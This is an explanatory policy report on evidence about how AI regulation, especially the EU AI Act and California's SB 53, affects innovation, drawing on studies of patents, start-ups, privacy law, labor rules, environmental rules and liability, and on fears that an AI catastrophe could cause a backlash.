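Amodei also wants to protect the American lead. His essay asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). A larger lead would give American companies more time for safety work, but it also makes a slowdown less attractive to Beijing, which would remain behind and short of chips. China's foreign ministry responded two days later by condemning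 "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition," Castillo and Chan report. But China has its own reasons to negotiate, since the head of its state security ministry has called for faster work on managing AI's security risks. To get an agreement, Washington might have to offer Beijing some of the chips that American companies rely on to stay ahead.

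## What happened to AI innovation where AI was regulated?

Most of the direct evidence comes from the European Union, which proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and is still phasing it in. The studies disagree. Europeans kept filing more AI patents, but founders started fewer AI companies in the EU relative to the United States, and approvals of AI medical devices did not noticeably change. Almost all the data predate the law's first duties, so the studies mainly measure reactions to the prospect of regulation. No known study isolates the effect of a frontier safety law.

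### When the AI Act's duties began

A law can change behavior before it applies, because founders and investors plan ahead. But a required test can delay a release only after the requirement takes effect. The EU published the final text of the AI Act in July 2024, more than three years after the proposal, and its duties start in stages.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
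| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, including the most capable ones |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | A ninth ban, on apps that make fake nude images of people |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2, 2027) |

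The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, so without one it has to guess what regulators will accept. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for the Act, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

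The amendment that postponed the duties is dated July 8, 2026, and was published in the EU's official journal on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The National Law Review reports that it took effect on July 27, six days before the duties for hiring software and similar systems were due to begin. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money on compliance more than a year early, while those that had gambled on a delay had saved it. Opponents of regulation often complain about uncertainty, and they have a point here, although the EU caused it by delaying a rule.

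### Patents kept growing

The most detailed study of patents is *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics. It uses a database of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office, about 102,000 of which concerned core AI techniques such as neural networks. AI applications from the EU were 98% higher in 2021, the year the EU proposed its AI Act, than the yearly average for 2016 to 2020. The increase was 79% for the United States and 102% for the rest of the world. Among patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, which tend to be more valuable, the increase was 127% for the EU and 105% for the United States.

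The comparison's main weakness is that 2021 is the only year it counts as after the proposal. The proposal was at most eight months old that year, and many of the inventions must have been under way before it. The comparison can show that the announcement did not cause patenting to collapse, but not what the Act did once it applied.

The growth rates are also less informative than they look, because AI patenting was already rising quickly and any later year would be well above the average of the previous five. Steady growth of about 28% a year would produce the European figure, and about 23% a year the American one, even if nothing changed in 2021. European patenting may have been growing faster all along.

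Tomić and Dragičević tried to deal with this by building a "synthetic EU," a weighted mix of countries whose AI patenting had followed a similar path before 2021. Half the weight went to the United States and the rest to Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. The real EU did better than the mix by 3.8 percentage points. They then repeated the exercise for 11 other countries, as if each had proposed the law. The EU's result ranked seventh out of 12, so the test showed no clear effect in either direction.

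A study of 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 estimated how much of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States was associated with each of six factors. In 2021 to 2023, research and development spending equaled 3.55% of the American economy and 2.22% of the EU's. The study's best-known finding is that regulation accounted for only 1.7% of that gap, or about 0.02 percentage points, and the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research spending accounted for far more.

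That is decent evidence against the general claim that red tape explains Europe's weak research spending, but it is hardly evidence about AI laws. Regulation was measured by an index of how far a country's rules restrict competition, which covers things like licenses and state ownership, and the data end before the AI Act became law. The 2% also can't be read as a portion of a total, because the six factors overlap and their shares add up to about 155%.

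The same patent records offer a test of whether Europe is losing its AI inventors to American companies. Each year from 2018 to 2022, patents with American inventors and European owners outnumbered those with European inventors and American owners, by between 22 and 47. But the records classify inventors by where they live, so a French researcher who invents something after moving to California counts as American. The test therefore misses the kind of brain drain that people worry about most.

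Patents are also a poor measure of innovation in frontier AI. Developers can keep a training method secret or publish it instead of patenting it, and a patent count gives a minor improvement the same weight as a method that makes a new generation of models possible.

### Start-ups fell behind

Evidence on start-ups is less favorable to the AI Act. A December 2025 thesis from an Italian university used data from the business database Crunchbase on more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023. It compared how the number of new companies changed in the EU and the United States after the Act was proposed in April 2021. The EU number had a statistically significant decline relative to the US number, and the result held in several checks, including comparisons with the rest of the world. The EU's 2018 privacy law had only a slight, temporary effect in the same data.

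Start-ups could well react to proposed rules more than large companies do. Founders choosing where to set up, and their investors, have to think about the rules that will apply in three or four years, when the company hopes to have a product and customers.

But the method measures a relative decline. If the number of new companies rose from 100 to 160 in the United States and from 100 to 130 in the EU, the comparison would show an EU shortfall of 30, even though the EU had 30% more new companies than before. The law would be responsible for that shortfall only if the two places would otherwise have grown equally.

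*Limited capital?* (Hennings and Schiereck, 2026) studied roughly 8,000 venture capital deals with AI companies in the United States and Europe. It treats the second quarter of 2021 as the start of the generative AI investment boom. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in the same quarter, so if a gap between the two regions appeared after that, either the boom or the law could explain it.

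Hennings and Schiereck found that Europe kept pace with the United States in the number of AI deals but fell far behind in the amount invested. From the third quarter of 2024, AI companies received about 60% of American venture capital and 31% of Europe's. The pattern remained when they left out Britain, which is outside the EU and accounts for almost a third of European venture capital. They attribute the gap to America's larger supply of risk-seeking money, though they did not try to measure the effect of any particular law.

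Both results can be true. One company may raise several rounds of funding, and each round counts as a deal, so Europe could have fewer new AI companies but a similar number of deals. The same would happen if the law mostly discouraged founders who would never have found an investor.

The size of the funding gap between American and European AI companies also suggests that AI regulation is not the main cause. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), American venture capital came to €1.33 trillion between 2020 and 2025, and 34% of it went to AI. European venture capital came to €252 billion, and 18% of it went to AI. That is about €452 billion for American AI companies and €45 billion for European ones. If European investors had put the same share into AI as Americans did, European AI companies would have received about €86 billion. So even if the AI Act explained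 the whole difference in shares, removing it would have closed only about a tenth of the gap.

### Why the results disagree

Patent and start-up counts mostly reflect the activity of different kinds of company. Large manufacturers file many patents, and they already have lawyers and quality managers who can deal with a new rule. Young software companies often file none. A law that deterred founders but not manufacturers would reduce the number of start-ups without changing the number of patents.

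The periods differ too. The patent comparison stops in 2021, before the rush that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The start-up data run to 2023 and include that rush, and many of the companies at its center were American.

Subsidies make the European figures even harder to interpret. The EU paired its AI rules with public money, including a €43 billion program for computer chips and about €15 billion for research on digital technology and industry. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the law as part of a package that also supports innovation. Tomić and Dragičević found that regulation and spending rose so closely together that they could not separate their effects. If the rules did some damage and the money offset it, the damage would not appear in the patent figures.

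That problem is probably worse for future studies than for this one. The chip program became law in September 2023, so it could hardly have paid for inventions that companies patented in 2021.

Tomić and Dragičević also found that AI patents rose along with the number of official EU documents on AI policy. They think companies responded to signs that Europe was committed to the technology. It is at least as likely that AI was becoming more important, so inventors filed more patents and officials wrote more about it.

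A deeper limitation of all these studies is that they have effectively one case of regulation to examine, however many patents or companies they count, because the 27 EU countries got the same law at the same time. Anything else that happened to Europe after 2021, such as the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, can look like an effect of the law.

In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) studied AI hiring and employment in 24 to 27 European countries. Two or three countries supplied most of the useful information, so the smallest effect the data could reliably detect was 1.8 to 4.5 times as large as the effect they estimated. A study with this limitation can miss a real effect.

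Comparing only two countries can produce meaningless results. Ion (2025), in *AI in Business*, compared France, which is under the AI Act, with Britain, which is not, and concluded that regulation lowered the share of businesses using AI by 35 percentage points. Before Ion adjusted for other differences between the countries, regulation appeared to raise that share. Official British figures that Ion cites put the share at 15% in September 2024, so a 35-point drop in a similar economy is implausible. Ion also used 2024 as the "after" year, when none of the Act's duties applied. The adoption figures in the comparison came from a dataset that a junior analyst had posted on Kaggle, a data-sharing website. The 35-point estimate is therefore very weak evidence that regulation prevents adoption.

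### Medical devices did not change much

Medical devices should be a good place to look for harm, because the EU AI Act adds duties to an industry that already needs approval for its products. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined six years of data on approvals, patent filings and venture capital for AI in health care, from before and after the Act's announcement, and found no sustained, statistically significant change. The one exception was a difference between the averages for EU and non-EU countries in data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

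Manufacturers evidently did not abandon Europe because of the announcement. But the duties for AI in medical devices do not take effect until August 2028, so the study could not measure the cost of complying with them.

The industry has forecast that later cost. COCIR, a European association of medical technology companies, predicted that under the proposed Act a device would take three times as long to assess in the EU as in the United States, and that compliance costs would rise by 30% to 40%. COCIR was lobbying for changes to the proposal, and nobody will be able to check its numbers for at least two more years.

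### What founders and investors said they would do

Surveys give a gloomier picture than the records of deals and approvals. *AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022) covered 113 AI start-ups in six EU countries and 15 venture capital firms while the AI Act was still a draft. About half the start-ups expected the law to slow their AI work, and nearly three-quarters of the investors expected it to make European start-ups less competitive. The share of start-ups considering leaving the EU or giving up AI is 16% in the report's summary but 12% in its main text. About 16% of the start-ups expected the law to help their business.

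Such answers, like the British founders' talk of moving abroad, are weak evidence of what people later do, and a founder who hopes to soften a bill has a reason to threaten to leave. AI associations that wanted changes to the draft ran this survey, and founders who disliked the law may have been more likely to reply. About a third of the start-ups had not looked into the Act before taking the survey, and all of the respondents were reacting to a version that legislators later changed.

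Hennings and Schiereck found that the number of European AI deals has since kept up with America's, which does not suggest an exodus. But the total could have held up even if investors moved away from medicine and hiring, where the law is strictest, toward safer products. Several investors told Liebl and Klein that they would make that shift. One said it had already moved a high-risk European start-up to the United States because of the threat of such rules. That is better evidence than a prediction, but it is only one company.

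The survey's longest interview suggests that people sometimes blame the AI Act for problems caused by older laws. A German-speaking start-up was developing software to warn intensive care staff of a dangerous rise in a patient's brain pressure. Under the existing rules for medical devices, it expected to pay €300,000 to €400,000 for certification and wait about a year for the assessment to start. It had already dropped a tool to reduce waste of donated blood because hospitals' data protection officers would not release the data. The founders were thinking of concentrating on music software instead. The AI Act added to their worries, but other laws had caused the specific losses they described.

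TechRound's *Experts Comment* cites a more recent survey, from February 2026, by ACT, a trade group for app developers. In it, 58% of developers in the EU and Britain reported that regulation had delayed a launch, and they put their average losses at €94,000 to €322,000 a year. These reports are more convincing than threats to leave because they describe delays that have already happened. Still, the developers judged for themselves what had caused the delays, and the sample includes Britain, which has no AI Act. The EU's duties for high-risk systems had also not yet started at the time.

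### Products that reached Europe late

Large American companies have repeatedly released AI products in Europe months after releasing them at home. These delays are the most visible drawback of European regulation so far, but laws other than AI safety regulation caused most of them.

| Product | US release | EU release | Law in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy law |
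| Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to open their products to competitors. Meta said the next month that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment and complained mainly about the rules on using Europeans' data for training. Tomić and Dragičević cite both announcements as typical of how technology executives talk about European rules.

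Meta's decision probably did more harm to innovation than Apple's. iPhone owners who waited five months for a writing tool lost some convenience. Meta released the weights of its multimodal Llama models under a license that excluded companies based in the EU, so European developers could not legally build on them while competitors elsewhere could.

Some delays have causes other than the law. Companies often launch in English first and add other languages later, or begin with a few countries while they build computing capacity. A company in a dispute with regulators may also benefit from blaming them for a delay. Still, the pattern is too consistent to dismiss, and it shows that a broad rule about data or competition can keep AI products out of a market even when nobody wrote it with AI in mind.

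These delays mostly affect the use of AI rather than its development. Google developed Bard at the same speed whether or not Italians could use it. A delay in Europe would slow frontier development only if a developer lost enough revenue or feedback to hold back its next model.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy imposed a much harsher restriction in 2023. On March 31, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until April 28. Because the ban was sudden and the rest of Europe kept access, economists could compare Italians with their neighbors.

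David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first studied more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They found that the Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also quickly started using tools to get around internet blocks, which helps explain the recovery.

In a later version of the paper, which covered more than 36,000 programmers, experienced programmers did worse on routine tasks during the ban, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. ChatGPT may have been misleading beginners in early 2023. The results changed between the two versions, which is a good reason not to quote the 50% drop on its own.

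Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI had share returns about 9% lower during the ban than less exposed companies. That is a large difference for the loss of one chatbot for four weeks, so investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules.

The Italian studies show that people and investors notice quickly when a government takes away a useful tool. They provide little evidence about disclosure laws, which leave the tool available. They are more relevant to proposals that would let a government block a model's release, although blocking a new model would leave customers with the old one.

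### California since January 2026

No known study isolates SB 53's effect on innovation. The law has applied for only eleven months, and its effect would be hard to study even with more time.

The law's effect on innovation is hard to measure mainly because researchers lack a comparison group. Developers in other states must also comply if they serve Californians. The law also covers too few companies for researchers to learn much from averages. Most of those companies were already publishing safety frameworks, so any effect is likely to be small, and a single large model released a month early or late could hide it.

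Developers have kept releasing frontier models throughout 2026, so the law has not stopped releases. It may have slowed them slightly, but nobody knows how many models developers would have released without it.

Researchers could still look for specific signs of harm. If the law discouraged growth, some developers might keep their revenue just below $500 million or their training runs just below 10²⁶ operations. If the required reports caused delays, developers might have taken longer to release models after training ended from January 2026 onward, though only they have the records to show it. If the law discouraged companies from releasing open-weight models, fewer American developers above the threshold would publish their weights.

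Europe may offer a somewhat better test, because its rules for the most capable models are stricter and took effect in August 2025. A researcher could check whether those models now reach the EU later than they reach other countries, and whether the gap grew after August 2026, when fines became possible. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will be a less useful test because the developers it covers already have to comply with California's.

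## What do studies of regulation in other industries show?

Older rules have measurably harmed innovation in several industries. Europe's privacy law discouraged American investors and probably many app developers, French labor rules made firms just below a size threshold less inventive, and lawsuits over medical implants drove away the suppliers that implant makers relied on. Environmental rules, by contrast, have often led companies to invent cleaner technology. Studies of these older rules are generally stronger evidence than studies of the EU AI Act, because they examine duties that were already in force. State frontier safety laws share few of the features that seem to have caused the harm, though some stricter proposals share more.

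### Venture capital after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) passed in April 2016 and took effect in May 2018. It limits what businesses may do with the personal data of people in the EU, wherever those businesses are based. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) examines venture capital deals from 2014 to 2019. Its triple-difference design compares the periods before and after Europe's privacy law, Europe with the United States, and industries that depend heavily on data with those that do not. In Europe's data-heavy industries, financing rounds with US investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups.

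To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose such rounds fell by 20% in Europe's data-heavy industries and by 5% in its other industries, while in the United States they rose by 10% and 6%. Data-heavy industries did 15 percentage points worse than other industries in Europe and 4 points better in the United States, so the estimated effect is a fall of 19 points. A recession that hit all European industries equally would not change the estimate, and neither would a worldwide rise in investors' interest in data companies.

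Many American investors changed roles instead of leaving, so European start-ups did not lose 19% of their funding. In an earlier version of the paper, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that US investors led about 21% fewer European deals after the GDPR took effect, relative to American deals. But deals that combined European and American investors became about 37% more likely, mainly because Americans joined rounds that Europeans led. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of that version by its publisher, the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and adds that the pullback eased over time.

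Comparisons with the United States may also exaggerate Europe's loss. If each side had 100 deals and 10 moved from Europe to America, Europe would have lost 10% of its deals but would have 18% fewer than America.

Jia and colleagues think uncertainty explains much of the pullback. Parts of the GDPR state general principles that courts had not yet interpreted, and many start-ups were waiting to see how the big technology platforms would comply, which some platforms announced only around the deadline. Investors barely reacted when the law passed in 2016 and pulled back only when it took effect. If investors treat the EU AI Act the same way, studies whose data end before its duties began will have missed most of the harm.

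After the GDPR, investment fell most for new companies and those that work with data. Investors in a start-up that builds on another company's model face no similar compliance risk under the state frontier safety laws. The GDPR is a better guide to the effects of a broad law like Colorado's original AI act.

### The apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the number of new ones by 47.2%.

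Those figures compare the periods before and after the law, without a real control group. Janßen and colleagues looked for one but found that apps were disappearing everywhere. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with between 37.7% and 50% of those from six other places, including India and Japan. They took this as a sign that the law affected developers worldwide, but something else that was removing apps worldwide could also explain it.

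A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) suggests that Google itself was removing the apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, then began its first big clear-out of outdated apps in ten years. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day the following March, before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop in its total number of apps that year.

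This is a serious objection to the estimate that a third of apps left because of the law. It weakens the estimate for new apps less, because launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out cannot explain. Still, launches had started to fall before the law took effect and were even lower in 2020, so the market may have been getting crowded. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR probably deterred many new apps, but other causes may well account for part of the 47.2% fall.

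The apps that left had only about 3.3% of the market between them. Apps that were never launched were probably a greater loss. Developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages launches prevents successful apps as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as launches overall.

Anyone who builds a new AI product faces the same unpredictability, but the costs differ greatly. A small app may earn so little that legal fees could make it not worth launching. A start-up that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run is unlikely to abandon it over model and incident reports that cost at most about $63,000 a year.

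### French firms that stayed below 50 employees

French labor law becomes much more demanding once a firm has 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) used this jump in costs to study 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007.

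Larger firms are more likely to file patents. In France, that likelihood rises steadily with size, dips just below 50 employees, and then rises more slowly. A firm with 49 workers that develops a better product may need to hire more people to make it, and hiring even one would bring all the duties that begin at 50 employees. Some firms avoid those duties by not developing the product.

Firms of that size might differ in other ways, so Aghion and colleagues also studied how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports suddenly grew. A French manufacturer cannot control how many cars China imports, so such growth is close to a natural experiment. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents two years later. The increase was much smaller for firms with 45 to 49 employees.

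Aghion and colleagues estimated the national loss by treating the rules as a tax on the profits of firms above the threshold. In their model, a tax at rate *t* multiplies such a firm's innovation by (1 − *t*)². Patenting rose with firm size 0.949 times as steeply above the threshold as below it, and setting (1 − *t*)² equal to 0.949 gives a tax of about 2.6%. After adding the effects on new firms and on the mix of firm sizes, they estimated that the rules reduced innovation in France by 5.7%, enough to lower annual economic growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. The estimate is imprecise. When they varied the tax within its margin of error, half of the estimated reductions in innovation fell between roughly 1% and 10%.

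The rules seem to have discouraged important inventions less than minor ones, since the dip below 50 employees almost vanishes for the most cited tenth of patents. If crossing the threshold costs a firm €100,000 a year, the firm would lose money on an improvement that took it past 50 employees and was worth €60,000 a year, but would still profit from a breakthrough worth €1 million. Allowing for this difference lowers the estimated national loss only to 5.3%, because minor improvements are valuable too. Other researchers, comparing countries, have found that job protection laws discourage radical inventions more than small ones, so the finding about important inventions is less certain.

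California's $500 million revenue threshold could have a similar effect on a developer just below it. If a developer made $100 million in profit on $500 million in revenue, state paperwork and an audit might cost it up to $1.6 million a year, or 1.6% of its profit. The French formula implies that it would innovate about 3% less. That estimate is probably too high, because the cost of a works council grows with the payroll, while the cost of writing a safety framework hardly changes as a company grows.

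AI developers are also less likely to stay below the threshold than French manufacturers. A developer growing as fast as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026 would take about five days to go from $490 million to $500 million in annualized revenue. Few companies would give up that growth to avoid publishing a safety framework.

The compute threshold is easier to stay under, because developers choose the size of their training runs. Aghion and colleagues found that the French rules encouraged labor-saving inventions, a natural response to a tax on hiring. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations might likewise encourage developers to build more capable models with less computation. That would do little harm to innovation, but it would let more of those models fall outside the law.

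### When rules encourage innovation

In 1991 Harvard Business School professor Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. Pollution is often wasted material, so a company forced to reduce it may find a cheaper way to work. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) reviews two decades of research on the idea. The weak form of Porter's hypothesis is that well-designed rules lead companies to innovate, and the strong form is that these innovations often save companies more than the rules cost them.

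Many economists doubt the strong form of Porter's hypothesis because a company that wants profits should not need a law to make it save money. Porter's defenders reply that managers put off investments that cost money now and pay off later. Companies also spend too little on research that their rivals can copy. The same problem could arise in AI safety if one developer pays to invent a better test for dangerous abilities and its competitors use it for free.

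The evidence for the weak form is fairly good. In one study that Ambec and colleagues cite, a 1% rise in spending on pollution control went with a 0.15% rise in research spending, though not with more patents overall. Studies that count only environmental patents mostly find an increase. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (2024), which combines the results of 58 papers, also found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. But some of that innovation may replace other work. At American paper mills, stricter rules diverted investment from productivity to pollution control.

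The strong form has less support. A survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries found that regulation led to environmental innovation, which improved business performance, but not by enough to cover the cost of the rules. But studies that look only at the first year or two may be too pessimistic. In 17 manufacturing industries in Quebec, stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, but gains by the third and fourth years more than made up for it. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, a later review, concludes that the harm to trade, jobs and productivity is small compared with general trends. It also concludes that the benefits of innovation do not seem to cover regulated companies' costs, though that comparison leaves out the value of cleaner air to everyone else.

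How a rule works matters as much as how strict it is. Until 1990 the United States required many power plants to remove a fixed percentage, up to 90%, of the sulfur dioxide from their smoke, which gave them no reason to remove more. Congress then switched to tradable permits, so a plant that cut its emissions further could sell the permits it no longer needed. Power companies found better ways to blend fuels and clean smoke, and complying cost much less than forecasters had expected.

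Regulators cannot easily copy that system for frontier AI because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe well enough to tax it or issue permits for it, as regulators can with tons of sulfur dioxide. State frontier safety laws let developers choose their own methods, as Porter recommended. But he also wanted strict rules, and these laws set no limit on how much risk a developer may accept. They are therefore unlikely to lead to much new safety technology or to hinder it.

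A closer parallel is the Toxics Release Inventory, an American program that makes factories publish how much of each toxic chemical they release. According to Ambec and colleagues, companies' share prices fell on average on the day the first figures came out, and the companies with the largest falls later reduced their emissions the most. Publicity changed their behavior without a legal limit on emissions. AI disclosure will probably have a weaker effect, because each developer writes its safety framework in its own way, which makes frameworks much harder for investors to compare than pounds of a chemical.

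### When suppliers abandoned medical implants

The most worrying precedent for AI comes from lawsuits. In the late 1980s, patients began to have serious problems with jaw implants, and the leading manufacturer, Vitek, filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Many patients then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Similar lawsuits followed over silicone breast implants. Because implants were a tiny part of their business, many big suppliers stopped selling materials to any implant maker.

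*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) measured the damage with a difference-in-differences study, comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. The study left out jaw and breast implants, so it covers products such as heart valves that the lawsuits did not concern. A 2019 draft estimated that implant patents fell 36% relative to patents for other devices. The decline was steeper among American companies than among foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers abroad. This difference makes it less likely that implant patents fell simply because patients had lost trust in implants.

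The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall noticeably, so a study of only the companies that patients were suing would have missed most of the harm. In 1998, Congress passed a law protecting suppliers from lawsuits if they had not helped design or make the implant. Implant patenting began a gradual recovery four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from safer products.

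Liability does not always have this effect. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies in which greater liability was associated with more research spending or more patents on average, probably because companies worked on safer designs. Their paper *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that lawsuits over one type of medical device led companies to introduce fewer new products of that type, but did not affect other types or reduce patenting. The implant case was worse because the lawsuits frightened suppliers whose materials the whole industry needed.

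Galasso and Luo say this could happen again in AI, because harm is hard to predict and many of the companies that build products are small enough to go bankrupt. A frontier developer is in much the same position as DuPont, since it sells one general-purpose product to thousands of businesses. If courts made it pay for any harm those businesses caused with its model, it might stop serving the riskiest ones, such as start-ups that design drugs. The state frontier safety laws create no such liability. SB 1047's duty of care came closer, and product liability could come closer still if courts applied it broadly.

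### Which features of a rule do the harm?

| Rule | Who has to deal with it | How clear the duty is | Choice of method | Estimated effect on innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Almost any business with personal data from the EU | Unclear at first | Fairly wide | 19.2% fewer of the US-backed rounds studied; probably fewer new apps |
| French labor rules | Every firm with 50 or more employees | Clear | Narrow | 5.7% less nationally |
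| Implant lawsuits | Suppliers as well as manufacturers | Unclear until a court decides | Wide | 36% fewer implant patents |
| Sulfur dioxide permits | Power plants | Clear | Wide | Better methods at lower cost |
| State frontier safety laws | A handful of AI developers | Mostly clear | Wide | Not yet measured |

A broad rule does more damage than a narrow one because it covers many businesses that can barely afford to comply. The GDPR applied to hobbyists with one app as well as to Google, whereas a frontier safety law applies to only a handful of developers.

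Size thresholds protect small companies but discourage some from growing. The harm depends on how much the duties increase at the threshold and how many companies are near it. Thousands of French firms have close to 50 employees, while very few frontier developers have close to $500 million in revenue. Legislators could reduce the remaining harm by phasing in the duties over a year or two after a developer passes the threshold.

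Companies need both clarity and flexibility. The French rules were clear but left firms little choice except to comply or stay small. The GDPR gave businesses more choice, but they could not be sure that regulators would accept what they chose. With sulfur dioxide permits, a power company knew exactly what it had to do and could do it however it liked. The state frontier safety laws come fairly close to offering both clarity and flexibility, partly because they require little. A vaguer duty, such as SB 1047's "reasonable care," would create the kind of uncertainty that made investors wary of the GDPR.

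None of the rules in the table made companies wait for permission to release a product, so these studies cannot show how much a licensing system for AI would slow innovation. The history of drug approval is a better guide. But research on power plants suggests one problem with licensing. In the 1970s, American air pollution rules were stricter for new plants than for existing ones, and power companies responded by keeping their old plants running longer. If an AI agency tested only new models, developers might likewise keep selling older ones, even when the new models were safer.

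## Why might a catastrophe hold AI back more than a law would?

A catastrophe could hold AI back more than a safety law because customers, investors and legislators might turn against every AI company, including those that weren't involved. That fear is reasonable, but it supports a particular law only if the law makes a catastrophe less likely or less damaging. Supporters have offered much less evidence that safety laws would do this than that a catastrophe would cause a backlash.

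The argument has four premises:

1. A catastrophe could happen without the law.
2. The law would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe.
3. A catastrophe would cause a backlash against the whole AI sector.
4. The backlash would cost more innovation than the law does.

Even if all four are true, the law may still reduce innovation overall, because it is certain to prevent some innovation, while the catastrophe might never happen. If the law lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, it would increase innovation overall only if the backlash to a catastrophe would prevent more than 100 times as much innovation as the law does.

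### Who has made the argument

An early version of this argument comes from *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022), a post on LessWrong, a forum where people debate the risks of AI. In the comments, lc imagined a large technology company releasing an AI agent that people install in infrastructure and military equipment, where it kills many people. Politicians would compete to condemn the industry, the company would close its AI research, and a new agency would supervise the other developers. But lc did not present this as a reason to pass a law first, and thought some of the restrictions would make developers safer.

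Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety helped sponsor California's SB 1047, used the prediction to argue for legislation. In August 2024, shortly before the legislature's final vote, he wrote in *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People* that a major disaster "could set a burgeoning industry back decades," as he believed the Three Mile Island accident had done to nuclear power. He concluded that reducing the chance of a disaster is often in an industry's long-term interest.

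Anthropic was more worried about what legislators would do. A month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, it warned in *The case for targeted regulation* that waiting could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that hampered progress without preventing the risks. It asked governments to act within 18 months, a period that ended in April 2026. California and New York passed laws in that time, but Congress did not.

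*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that a single disaster could "undermine public trust, stall innovation, and leave the United States trailing global competitors." CNAS thinks an accident would help China, which is what opponents of AI laws usually say about regulation.

The full commentary in Just Security recommends mild remedies, such as keeping AI experts in government, testing models in partnership with companies, collecting incident reports centrally and agreeing in advance who would respond to a crisis. It also warns against letting "speculative fears" lead to heavy-handed rules. It is therefore decent support for a law like SB 53, but not for a licensing agency.

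Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor of AI, compares AI with the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in 1937. He said the disaster made airships "a dead technology from that point on," according to Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*. Wooldridge called a similar moment for AI "very plausible" in The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026). He blamed "unbearable" commercial pressure to release products before anyone has tested them properly. His comparison is about danger and the loss of confidence, and doesn't depend on any particular law.

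AI executives have similar fears. The Economist reported in *Accelerate like hell* (March 2026) that they privately "fret about a 'Chernobyl moment'". By October, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it did not treat any scenario in its exercises as inevitable.

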